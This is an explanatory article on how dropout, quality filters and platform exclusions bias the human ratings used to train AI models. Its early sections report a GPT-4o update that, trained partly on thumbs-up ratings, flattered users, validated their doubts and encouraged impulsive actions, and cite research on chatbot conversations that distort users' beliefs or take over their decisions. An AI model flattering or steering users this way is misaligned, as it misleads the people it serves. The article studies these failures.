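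Changes in who rates can also look like changes in how people use a product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and value judgments. The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. They suggest that better models may have given people fewer plain errors to complain about. If 100 ratings concern errors and 10 concern personal advice, halving the error ratings raises the share about advice from 9% to 17%, even though people ask for advice no more often than before.

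Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave these potentially harmful conversations a higher share of thumbs up than the average for rated conversations. When users had acted on the AI's advice or words, approval was well below average and the conversations often contained signs of regret. Someone who regrets a message a week after sending it may never return to change the rating, in which case the dataset records only the early approval.

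### Thumbs data and the flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a GPT-4o update that it finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. The update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward signal based on these ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses." In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

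OpenAI used optional ratings to help train a widely used model, and thinks they probably made the model more flattering. We can't tell from its account whether missing ratings were the cause, because OpenAI gives no rating rate and does not compare users who rated with those who did not.

The same thumbs ratings could have occurred whether or not the silent users would have changed the result. Suppose 60% of all users are pleased with flattering answers and 70% with candid ones. If 3% of those pleased by flattery press thumbs up, while 1% of everyone else presses the button that matches their view, 82% of ratings for flattering answers are thumbs up, compared with 70% for candid ones. Ratings from all users would have reversed this result and favored candid answers. But it could also be that 82% of all users are pleased with flattery when they read it, in which case flattering answers would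 have received the same share of thumbs up if everyone had rated them.

OpenAI's tests before the release slightly favor the second explanation. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI's measures in such tests include usage patterns, which cover people who never rate anything. However, OpenAI does not report the measures separately. To tell the two explanations apart, it would need opinions from a random sample of the users who gave no ratings.

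## Annotators removed by quality checks

Developers also exclude annotators whose finished work fails a quality check, and this often improves the data. Suppose 58% of honest annotators call a chatbot's reply safe, but 15% of all annotators click "unsafe" on everything to finish quickly. Then only 49% of the ratings will be "safe," and removing the clickers restores the 58% majority. However, developers can see only who failed a check, not who was honest. If people with one opinion fail more often than people with another, exclusion biases the dataset just as dropout does.

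### How honest annotators fail

Developers commonly use six kinds of check, and an honest annotator can fail any of them.

| Check | What the developer looks for | How an honest person can fail | A technical fault with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention question | A missed instruction or an absurd choice | Skims a long instruction or reads it in a second language | Part of the page doesn't load |
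| Item with a known answer | A wrong answer | Notices an ambiguity that the developer overlooked | A faulty button records the neighboring option |
| Speed limit | Work that seems too fast to be careful | Reads quickly or finds the choice easy | The timer restarts when the page reloads |
| Agreement with others | Unusual ratings | Holds a minority opinion | One response appears cut off, so the annotator judges different text |
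| Audit of written reasons | Vague or irrelevant explanations | Writes briefly or in a second language | The text box loses part of the explanation |
| Detection of bots and AI-written answers | Automated behavior or machine-like prose | Pastes in a translation | A shared connection makes several people look like one |

The number of mistakes a developer tolerates greatly affects how many honest annotators are removed. If an honest annotator slips on 3% of attention questions and the task contains five, a rule that excludes people after one failure removes 14% of honest annotators, while a rule that requires two failures removes less than 1%. But this calculation assumes that slips are independent. A slider that doesn't work on someone's phone probably won't work on the next question either, so tolerating one mistake does little to help people whose page is broken.

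Even an accurate check can remove many honest people, because they usually outnumber careless ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators are careless, and a check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest annotators. It removes 125 people, 45 of them honest, and cuts the careless share from 10% to 2.3%. The check may be well worth using if those 45 hold much the same opinions as everyone else.

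Items with known answers are safest when nobody could reasonably disagree about them, which rules out most of the items in a values dataset.

### When filters remove dissenters

Many developers filter out annotators whose ratings seem unusual, which requires no special questions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such filters remove spammers, who submit answers without properly doing the task, or people who disagree with the majority.

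The analysis required datasets whose makers had already identified spammers by other means and kept their ratings. In DICES-350, 123 annotators each judged the same 350 items from conversations with AI systems on a three-point safety scale, and the makers marked 19 annotators (15%) as spammers. The other dataset, which is not AI feedback data, was a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork on a seven-point scale. Its makers marked 40 workers (19%) as spammers. Both sets of makers reportedly combined manual checks, attention checks and other records, but they could still have marked some honest people by mistake.

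Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by reliability in several ways and removed them from the bottom up:

- Cohen's kappa measures how often two people agree, after allowing for chance. They averaged each annotator's kappa with all the others.
- CrowdTruth also scores agreement, but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items.
- MACE is a statistical model that assumes each item has one correct answer. It estimates how often each annotator gives that answer and how often the annotator falls back on a personal habit, such as always choosing "no."
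- Random removal served as a baseline.

In the worker survey, no method classified workers as spammers or honest more accurately than removing nobody would have. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing an honest worker subtracts one, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff were honest.

The results for DICES-350 were better. Removing annotators with Kappa or MACE was more accurate than removing nobody, as long as fewer than 10% were removed. Accuracy was highest when about 2% to 4% were removed, which is only two to five people, so at least 14 of the 19 marked spammers stayed in the data. Removing annotators with CrowdTruth quickly became less accurate than removing nobody.

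Fleisig and colleagues also compared each item's average rating after filtering with its average among annotators not marked as spammers. In the survey, the three methods barely changed the gap between these averages when they removed less than 5% of workers, but widened it when they removed more. In DICES-350, CrowdTruth widened the gap much faster than the other methods. All of them eventually widened it, and most also reduced the variety of ratings. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their ratings, which would be about six people in DICES-350 and ten in the survey. This figure comes from only two datasets, and a project flooded with bots would have to remove far more annotators, preferably using evidence other than their ratings.

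The filters did poorly partly because developers often design them to catch people who click at random. Most of the marked spammers had rating patterns much like everyone else's. Those who stood out, most clearly in DICES-350, were less random than honest annotators and tended to repeat the same answer. Fleisig and colleagues measured randomness with entropy, which is zero for someone who always gives one answer and highest for someone who uses every option equally often.

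An annotator who repeats the popular answer can score well on agreement. Suppose 100 annotators rate a reply. Of the 85 honest ones, 51 call it safe and 34 call it unsafe, so true support for "safe" is 60%. The other 15 click "safe" without reading, which raises measured support to 66%. If the developer then removes the ten annotators who agree least with the rest, all ten are honest annotators who answered "unsafe", and measured support rises to 73%, which more than doubles the error.

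Fleisig and colleagues confirmed the pattern with artificial spammers. All three methods worked well when the spammers clicked at random, but kappa and CrowdTruth did worse than removing nobody when the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE identified these spammers perfectly in DICES-350 but failed in the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so someone who always gave it looked highly competent.

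Dataset makers may feel pressure to judge data quality by annotator agreement even when they expect annotators to disagree. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built language, image or mixed datasets. One said majority voting can stifle diverse opinions on subjective tasks. Zhao and colleagues add that paper reviewers may still ask for agreement scores and treat low ones as a sign of poor data.

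Other researchers can rarely check whether a filter removed spam or dissent. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that they could use. Some teams, including those behind the preference datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2, had never identified spammers. In three other cases, the team had removed only one annotator. Several teams had identified spammers but could no longer provide the spammers' ratings. Without those ratings, nobody can calculate how many of the removed annotators simply held unpopular opinions.

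### Removing people who contradict themselves

Developers can avoid penalizing minority opinions by checking whether each annotator's ratings are consistent with their own earlier ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Someone who rates the same reply very differently the second time may have no real opinion of it. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a reliable consistency score needs 15 to 20 repeats per person, so an annotator would have to rate roughly 200 to 400 items. This is practical for contracted annotators but not for someone who compares twenty pairs on Prolific.

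A strict rule would also remove many ordinary people. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 annotators on Prolific each rated how harmful 150 prompts to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

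Some contradictions may come from the rating scale. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign that the person had no real opinion, but accept that the person may have misunderstood the scale. A slider that failed to register a movement would leave a similar record.

To study the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each annotator an inconsistency ratio:

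inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Annotators with lower ratios tended to rate prompts as more harmful (correlation −0.65), and the more consistent half rated them 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

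In the abstract of the latest version of their paper, they report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure probably combines these results, which total 28 prompts (18.7%), but only the 17 changes come from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

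The reported 13-point shift in average ratings also needs correcting, because it is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Even 11.3% is probably higher than an ordinary project should expect. This filter removes half of the annotators, far more than most quality checks do. Li and colleagues also aimed for 84% of their prompts to be borderline cases, in the middle of their harm scale, where majorities are narrow and easy to reverse. Samples of five people also vary by chance.

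The ratio may also penalize careful judgment. An annotator who gives 20 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods has paid closer attention to each prompt than one who rates every self-harm prompt near 100, but has a higher variance within that theme. Li and colleagues deliberately varied the severity of their prompts, so some of the people the filter removes may be drawing sensible distinctions. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

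Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted much of the inconsistency. A filter based on their ratio would therefore probably not remove one social group more often than others, but it would remove permissive annotators more often than strict ones. They leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

### Attention tests and written reasons in Community Alignment

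Developers can also distinguish an unusual opinion from a careless click by asking annotators to explain their choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used this approach for Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons. Its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four AI responses according to their own opinions.

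All annotators first completed ten training tasks. About 9% of the training tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with an essay, a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more tests. These tests suit a preference dataset because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

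An annotator could still fail a quality check because of how the page worked. The instructions warned that it had two scrollbars and that responses could take a few minutes to appear. Someone who missed a scrollbar might never have seen the only relevant response. Annotators could reject a task and report a problem with the chat or the tool. These reports help separate technical faults from carelessness, but only if the annotator notices the fault. Many people over 55 had so much trouble with the tool that they needed help over live video calls.

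Zhang and colleagues also set standards for groups of 500 annotators who shared a country and language. A group could move on to the main task only after passing 85% of its attention tests and receiving a medium or high rating on 85% of its audited explanations. Group results can reveal technical problems, since a low pass rate in one language may be due to a bad translation rather than careless annotators.

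In the main task, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices. Zhang and colleagues removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted text, or appeared to have used AI to write it. Two poor explanations could be enough for removal. They mainly tried to improve quality through extra guidance, but removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple checks, equal to about a tenth of the number in the published dataset.

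Small differences in how auditors rate explanations can lead to large differences in how often annotators are removed. Suppose auditors read ten explanations from each annotator and exclude anyone who receives two or more poor ratings. An honest annotator with a 5% chance of a poor rating on each explanation has a 9% chance of being removed. For another honest annotator who writes less fluently and has a 15% chance of a poor rating each time, the chance of removal is 46%.

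Fluency in English mattered in this project because annotators had to write every explanation in English for the vendor to audit, even though 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. The vendor had also screened annotators for some knowledge of English. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent places where people don't speak English. Auditors may also mistake a native speaker's dialect for poor work. One dataset maker interviewed by Zhao and colleagues had seen quality filters for text remove African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular.

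AI-written answers are one of the strongest reasons to filter. An AI agent can read an attention question, choose the right answer and write a fluent explanation, so passing these checks does not prove that a person did the work. Its answers may also reflect the model's preferences instead of the annotator's. Zhang and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people with answers written by 21 AI models. The models' answers in English almost all favored secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The study measured what models write, not how they rate answers, but models may well give higher ratings to answers like their own. If people are evenly split between a religious and a secular reply, and 20% of annotators let a model choose for them and it picks the secular one, measured support for the secular reply rises from 50% to 60%.

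An AI-text detector reduces this bias only if it identifies the right people. An honest annotator in Brazil might write an explanation in Portuguese, translate it with an AI tool and paste it in. The developer would see pasted text in polished, machine-like English, even though the opinion is the annotator's own. Allowing annotators to write in any language and translating their explanations afterward would remove one cause of such mistakes.

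### Separating spam from group disagreement

Another approach is to keep disagreement when it follows a pattern across a group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends the statistical model MACE, which assumes one correct answer per item, by allowing each group of annotators its own correct answer. If people over 60 consistently call a message rude and younger people don't, the model can keep both answers instead of treating the smaller group as careless.

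NUTMEG assumes that an annotator either gives the group's answer, with probability θ, or falls back on a personal habit. The chance that the annotator gives the group's answer is therefore:

θ + (1 − θ) × (chance that the habit produces the same answer)

Suppose an annotator answers carefully 90% of the time (θ = 0.9) and otherwise picks one of two options at random. Their chance of giving the correct answer is 95%. But if they belong to a minority that disagrees with the majority on 20% of items, they will match the majority's answer only 77% of the time. A model that treats the majority's answer as correct would then estimate θ at 0.54, which implies that the annotator answers carelessly 46% of the time instead of 10%.

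Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five ratings for each of 500 items. NUTMEG's reliability estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG recovered the majority's answers about as well as older methods did, and it recovered the minority's answers much better when the groups often disagreed.

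However, the artificial data suited the model because everyone in a group shared the same opinion and the spammers answered at random. NUTMEG can represent spammers who repeat one answer, the kind that stood out in DICES-350, but this test does not show how well it finds them.

Recovering a small group's answers also takes many more ratings per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five ratings per item were enough for NUTMEG to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. When the minority made up 10%, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15. With five randomly chosen annotators per item, 59% of items have no rating from a group that makes up 10% of annotators, so NUTMEG has to infer the group's answers from other items.

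On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's output predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's output or unfiltered ratings, but the differences for offensiveness ratings were not significant. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness in that dataset did not follow the demographic groups they used. Some people objected to vulgar words even in an encouraging message, while others excused an unkind message if it seemed sarcastic.

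An honest annotator who disagrees with their own group can still look like a spammer. A developer can divide annotators into narrower groups, such as older women with degrees instead of all women, but each group then has fewer members and needs more ratings per item.

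## Whose judgments are lost

Researchers rarely know what judgments the people who left a task would have made, so they compare those who left with those who stayed, using details that participants gave at the start, usually age, gender and education. Most of these comparisons come from online experiments, surveys and general crowdwork, and very few from AI feedback.

### Age, gender and education

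The largest comparison, *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments* (Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke, 2017), covers 7,674 unpaid volunteers on LabintheWild, a website that offers short experiments in return for personal feedback. They rated the look of websites, picked related words in a test of thinking style, or took a color vision test. *Experimental investigation on the effects of website aesthetics on user performance* (Thielsch, Haines and Flacke, 2019) asked members of a German online panel to solve problems on a medical website for a chance to win a book voucher. *The surprising power of a click requirement* (Epstein and Zankich, 2022) recruited Mechanical Turk workers to answer 25 questions about illegal, immoral or controversial things they had done.

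| Study | Lost | Kept | Age | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | About 20% | About 80% | No effect | No effect | Not tested |
| Thielsch and colleagues | 195 | 418 | Lost group 2.6 years older (p = 0.06) | 52% women among the lost, 62% among the kept (p = 0.07) | 76% and 77% qualified for university (p = 0.96) |
| Epstein and Zankich | 72 | 1,500 | Gap of about two years (p = 0.10) | No significant difference (p = 0.50) | No significant difference (p = 0.51) |

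None of the three teams found a statistically significant difference. Epstein and Zankich also found none in race or ethnicity (p = 0.60). *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024) describes a much smaller trial of new software for crowdworkers, in which 22 of 77 people dropped out. The dropouts did not differ significantly from the others in gender or in whether they preferred to do one thing at a time or several at once. With only 22 dropouts, the trial could have missed a large difference.

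The German study came closest to finding a gender gap in dropout. Of the 613 people who clicked on the invitation, 195 did not finish, but the published percentages fit a group of 162, so about 33 people probably left before giving any details. Thielsch and colleagues tested three gender categories together. Comparing women with everyone else instead gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence given that they tested three traits. Even if the gap is real, it hardly changed the sample, since women made up 59% of the people whose gender was apparently known and 62% of those who finished.

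*Survey Breakoff*, however, reports that education was significantly related to who quit web surveys, and that the people who quit had not seemed inattentive. Panels that return to the same people can also lose them between sessions. Frankel (2014) notes that earlier research on panels concentrated on people who move often and are hard to reach, such as the young and members of minorities. A project that keeps the same annotators for years could lose those groups even if they finish a single session as reliably as anyone else.

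### Why people take part

Jun and colleagues found clearer differences in motives. They first asked 178 visitors why they took part and sorted the answers into five reasons: boredom, fun, comparing oneself with others, learning about oneself, and helping science. Visitors who came later rated each reason on a five-point scale before taking part.

Dropout ranged from 10% in the thinking-style experiment to 38% in the website ratings, which took twice as long. With these differences between experiments accounted for, each extra point on the scale for helping science lowered the odds of dropping out by 15%, and each extra point on the boredom scale raised them by 6%. If 20% of the people who cared least about helping science dropped out, about 12% of those who cared most would. Moving from the lowest to the highest boredom score would raise dropout from 20% to 24%.

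Only the effect of helping science remained significant when Jun and colleagues added age and gender to their analysis. They had to omit the color vision test, which asked for age at the end and so had no recorded age for many people who left. Jun and colleagues still consider age important, because younger visitors were more often bored and bored visitors were more likely to leave. But both links are weak, and together they imply that someone 30 years younger has only about 4% higher odds of leaving.

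Galesic also found in *Dropouts on the Web* that people who dropped out of an online survey often reported less interest and more burden than others. Similar losses could affect public websites where volunteers compare chatbots. If people who want to help research check facts, while bored visitors choose whichever answer amuses them, the first group's greater persistence would tilt the data toward accurate answers. Jun and colleagues did not test this in the LabintheWild study. They measured whether visitors gave a website the same rating twice, not which designs they preferred, and found only weak links between motives and consistency. Paid annotators' motives may also vary less, since most of them want the money.

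### Who fails attention checks

In the same study, Jun and colleagues gave 1,999 visitors a consent form with a hidden instruction to click on the last word of a sentence, and 7.6% did so. Among people with the same motives, the odds of failing this attention check were 3% lower with each extra year of age. The researchers write that men were 1.8 times as likely as women to fail, but their reported odds ratio implies that men's odds of failing were nearly twice women's.

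This is a far larger gender difference than any they found in dropout. In a group with equal numbers of men and women and the same overall pass rate, about 5% of men and 10% of women would pass, so keeping only those who passed would leave a group that was about 65% women. A check that seems neutral can select by age and gender, though an easier check would change the sample much less, and no sensible developer would remove 92% of annotators for skimming a consent form.

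The effect of this selection depends on the task. Visitors who passed the check answered an average of 57.4 of the 84 color vision questions correctly, compared with 55.2 for those who did not pass. In the website and thinking-style experiments, the two groups' results did not differ significantly.

### Who does not understand the item

For the values dataset *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English social media comments were. The final dataset covers 4,309 annotators, who each saw 40 items and could skip an item by choosing "I do not understand this message." The researchers removed those answers before analyzing the ratings.

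| Group | Average share of items not understood |
|---|---|
| Men | 3% |
| Women | 5% |
| Under 50 | 4% |
| 50 and over | 5% |
| North America, Oceania, Western Europe | 6% |
| Indian cultural sphere | 4% |
| Arab countries, Latin America | 3% |
| East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa | 2% |

The regional pattern is surprising, because two of the three regions with the highest rates consist largely of English-speaking countries. Davani and colleagues had accepted only people who said they read and wrote English very well, so some annotators elsewhere may have guessed rather than admit that a comment confused them. If so, a region with few missing answers could have more unreliable answers.

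These gaps are statistically significant but have little effect on overall averages. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of annotators from North America and sub-Saharan Africa, and their average ratings differ by a full point on the five-point scale. Losing 6% of one group's answers and 2% of the other's would shift the combined average by only 0.01 points. The effect could be much larger for a single comment, such as one that depends on regional slang.

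Davani and colleagues also removed anyone who failed one of five control questions with plainly inoffensive text, and did not count them among the 4,309. They recruited to quotas, which can make a sample look balanced even if some groups drop out or are removed more often than others. They aimed for at least 15% of annotators in every region to be 50 or older, partly because older people use crowdsourcing platforms less. They reached only 13% in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa.

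### First language, disability and income

None of these studies compared dropouts with finishers by first language. D3CODE cannot provide this comparison because people who reported weaker English did not take part. Long responses in a second language probably lead some annotators to quit, and some Figure Eight workers gave difficult language as a reason for abandoning tasks, but it is unknown how many quit for this reason.

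The evidence on disability is even thinner. Thielsch and colleagues excluded 31 people with color blindness (12 reported it and 19 failed a picture test) because the experiment compared color schemes. A developer collecting preferences between AI-generated charts would have less reason to exclude them, since color-blind people also read charts and may prefer different ones. For blind people and people with limited dexterity, the barriers described earlier are real, but the number of judgments lost to them can still only be presumed.

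Income affects whose judgments are lost mainly through the choice of device. Struminskaya, Weyandt and Bosnjak (2015), in *The Effects of Questionnaire Completion Using Mobile Devices on Data Quality*, review an American study in which smartphone respondents had less education and lower incomes than people on tablets and computers. Hispanic and African-American respondents also used phones and tablets more than others. But in a Dutch study from the same review, smartphone users were more likely to be highly educated.

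Merle, Gearhart and colleagues (2015), in *Computers, Tablets, and Smart Phones*, found no difference in education by device in two American samples of 487 and 1,046 people. Smartphone users were younger, averaging about 38 in both samples, compared with 50 and 48 for desktop users. Women made up two thirds of smartphone users in the larger sample, but device use did not differ significantly by gender in the smaller one. Merle and colleagues analyzed only completed questionnaires, although 1,871 people had responded to the invitation for the larger survey. Their figures describe phone users who finished, who may differ from those who gave up.

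The most consistent finding across these studies is that phone users are younger, while findings on education and gender vary by country and sample. The surveys are more than ten years old, from a time when few people answered on a phone. In Décieux and Sischka's more recent survey of German emigrants, phone users were again younger, and less often highly educated.

People who own only a phone could not switch devices if an annotation page barred phones. They are probably poorer than average, but these comparisons don't show who they are because the surveys recorded the device people used, not the devices they owned.

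### Balanced samples with missing opinions

Even among people of the same age, gender and country, dropout can depend on how they judge a response. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are asked whether an AI response is harmful, and 56 in each group think it is. In each group, a quarter of those 56 find the response so unpleasant that they close the page. That leaves 42 men who call it harmful and 44 who don't, and the same numbers of women. The sample is still half women, so it passes a test for gender balance, but the share who call the response harmful has fallen from 56% to 49%.

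An experiment by Epstein and Zankich suggests that asking workers to confirm their agreement to a privacy notice can lead some of them to leave. Workers were randomly assigned to see no privacy notice, a brief mention of the terms of service, or an explicit warning that the website would store their answers and might share them with authorities. Some of those who saw a notice also had to click to confirm that they agreed. Among workers who saw a notice, 8.3% left when they had to click, compared with 1.9% when they did not.

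Because the assignment was random, the click probably caused most of the extra departures. The people who left resembled the others in age, gender, education and race. Epstein and Zankich did not measure personality, but they suspect that those who left differed in personality and disliked disclosing private information. The click also made those who stayed more guarded. They admitted to about 8.1 of the 25 acts on average, compared with 10.8 among people who saw no notice.

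A feedback project might similarly ask annotators to agree that a company may train AI on their answers. People who distrust AI companies could leave at that point, and they might also have judged the AI's responses more harshly. This is a presumption. Kim and colleagues compared trust in AI only for 65 people lost to technical errors, who had not chosen to leave.

There is better evidence that opinions about other subjects affect who stays. Opponents of gun control were more likely to quit Zhou and Fishbach's writing task. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes experiments on a proposed interactive television service. People with little interest in the service were far more likely to drop out of a long questionnaire than a short one, so the completed long questionnaires overstated how much people liked the idea. An annotator who finds AI-written stories dull has a similar reason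 to quit before rating them all.

People's interest in a subject, as well as their opinions about it, can affect whether they drop out. *Do Question Topic and Placement Shape Survey Breakoff Rates?* describes a 2020 telephone survey in Haiti in which researchers randomly placed questions about COVID-19 near the start or the end. The researchers report limited evidence that early placement reduces dropout. People who were more worried about the disease were less likely to hang up after hearing the questions. If annotators show the same tendency, a values dataset about medical advice could overrepresent people who worry about their health.

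### Disturbing material

Distress is the clearest reason to expect the strongest judgments to go missing, but there appears to be no published count of annotators who left because of it. Han and colleagues did not ask about distress separately in their survey of crowdworkers.

The available evidence is testimony, mostly from people who did the work full time. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports on workers in Nairobi who reviewed violent and graphic posts and say that the job damaged their mental health. In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024), a data worker describes the lack of psychological support for people who review graphic material. These accounts are good evidence that the work can cause harm, but they don't show how many people stopped doing it, or whether those who stopped would have rated the material as more harmful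 than their colleagues did.

Some distressed workers may also be forced out. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, a worker identified as Vivian describes a system that counted tasks per hour. Small drops in output or disagreements with automated quality assessments could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. Vivian was eventually put "on the bench" and never called back. The account does not link this to upsetting content, but if a worker needed ten minutes to recover from a violent video, such a system would record the pause as a performance problem.

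Staff turnover is a poor measure of how many annotators quit because of distress, since many leave for other reasons. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports layoffs at Sama, a data annotation firm that had worked for Meta and OpenAI. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that seven months later the company was winding down and selling its assets. Departures on this scale could hide any number caused by distress. They also make it harder for a developer to find former annotators and ask why they stopped.

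A better test would compare the early ratings that annotators who later quit and those who stayed gave to mild passages. If those who quit had rated these passages as more harmful, the dataset would probably understate the harm of severe passages.

### Countries cut off by platforms

A platform can also remove all of a country's annotators at once. In March 2024 Remotasks, a data-labeling subsidiary of Scale AI, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, according to a Rest of World investigation that Gold summarizes. Okinyi, who had worked for Remotasks in Nairobi, estimates that the company closed thousands of accounts in African countries.

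The closure interrupted workers in the middle of projects. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* quotes an email telling Kenyan workers that the company had taken them off their current project and would pay them for what they had completed. But Okinyi reports that months earlier, the payment service AirTM had stopped workers from withdrawing their earnings, and that it later returned the funds to Remotasks.

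It is unclear how many preference judgments the closure removed, because Remotasks workers also did unrelated jobs such as labeling laser scans for cars. In any project that did ask for opinions, the closure removed workers regardless of their individual performance or views. It could still cause bias if opinions differed between countries, because any replacements would come from other countries.

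Such restrictions have continued. Okeke (2026) writes that Nigerians are systematically shut out of the most valuable AI training platforms, although the work requires little more than a computer and a reliable connection. Dropout rates don't include them, just as they don't include people excluded by bans on phones.

Some of them work anyway, on accounts registered in other countries. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters joined a WhatsApp group whose organizer, using a Kenyan number, offered verified US, Canadian and Philippine accounts on Outlier, another Scale AI platform. Another man with a Kenyan number wanted someone in Spain to open an account for him.

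These workers' judgments are recorded under the wrong country. If people elsewhere operate 10% of the accounts registered in the United States, and their support for a response is 20 points higher than real American annotators' support, the dataset will overstate American support by 2 points. A comparison of dropouts and finishers by country would contain the same error. Closing the false accounts corrects the American figure, but it also removes judgments from people whose countries the platform had already excluded.

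## Effects on preference datasets and the models trained on them

Missing judgments affect chatbot users only if they change the model that a developer trains. This effect is hard to trace because most published datasets contain little information about anyone except the people who remained.

### What dataset papers disclose

PRISM is one of the better-documented preference datasets. Kirk and colleagues recruited people on Prolific for a survey about their background and values, followed by six conversations with AI models. Of the 1,500 people who completed the survey, 104 (6.9%) did not go on to the conversations, leaving 1,396.

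The payment terms may have encouraged some of the 104 to stop after the survey, since participants were paid for each stage they finished but received nothing for a stage they left partway through. Others may have had technical trouble. Cyberattacks on November 28 and December 1, 2023 interrupted people's conversations, and most, but not all, of those affected came back hours or days later. The published breakdown does not divide the 104 by cause. Because they completed the survey, PRISM includes their backgrounds and stated values, and other researchers can compare them with the people who stayed. No such data exist for anyone who quit during the survey or turned back on reading that the task did not work on mobile devices.

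Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two on something that reflected the participant's values and two on something controversial. Some participants misunderstood, had technical problems or lost count, so the researchers marked a balanced subset for analysis. It includes only people who had at least one conversation of each type, and takes either one or two of each type from each person. The subset contains 6,669 of the 8,011 conversations and 1,246 of the 1,500 participants, about 83% of each, although Kirk and colleagues give the share of conversations as 84%.

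These totals imply that 977 people contributed six conversations to the subset and 269 contributed three, so only about two thirds of those who finished the survey had the full set the design called for. The rule also excludes anyone who had six conversations but avoided controversy, so the subset could overrepresent people who enjoy an argument. In this case the loss did little harm. Kirk and colleagues' ranking of the 21 AI models based on the subset agreed closely with their ranking based on all the conversations.

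PRISM also shows how replacements can hide attrition. Some participants' places timed out because of the cyberattacks, and Prolific gave those places to other people from the same demographic groups. Many of the original participants then returned, and Kirk and colleagues paid and kept everyone, so the American and British samples grew from a planned 600 people to 727. Prolific also reassigns a place to a different demographic group if it takes too long to fill, as places for people over 65 may. A sample can therefore reach its target size with too few older people.

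Three other datasets disclose less. Community Alignment is Meta's preference dataset, and D3CODE is the values dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of AI responses from people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. In the table, "not given" means the main account of the dataset doesn't include a number.

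| Dataset | People in the dataset | Started | Dropped out | Lost to technical failure | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Not given | 104 after the survey, causes not given | Not given | Not given |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Not given | Not given | Not given | More than 350 |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Those who failed control questions, number not given |
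| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

None of the four reports how many people started, so nobody can calculate their attrition rates. The 1,095 participants recruited by Ali and colleagues supplied 27,375 ratings, or exactly 25 each. That total is compatible with almost any amount of dropout, because the platform may have replaced people who left, or the researchers may have deleted unfinished work.

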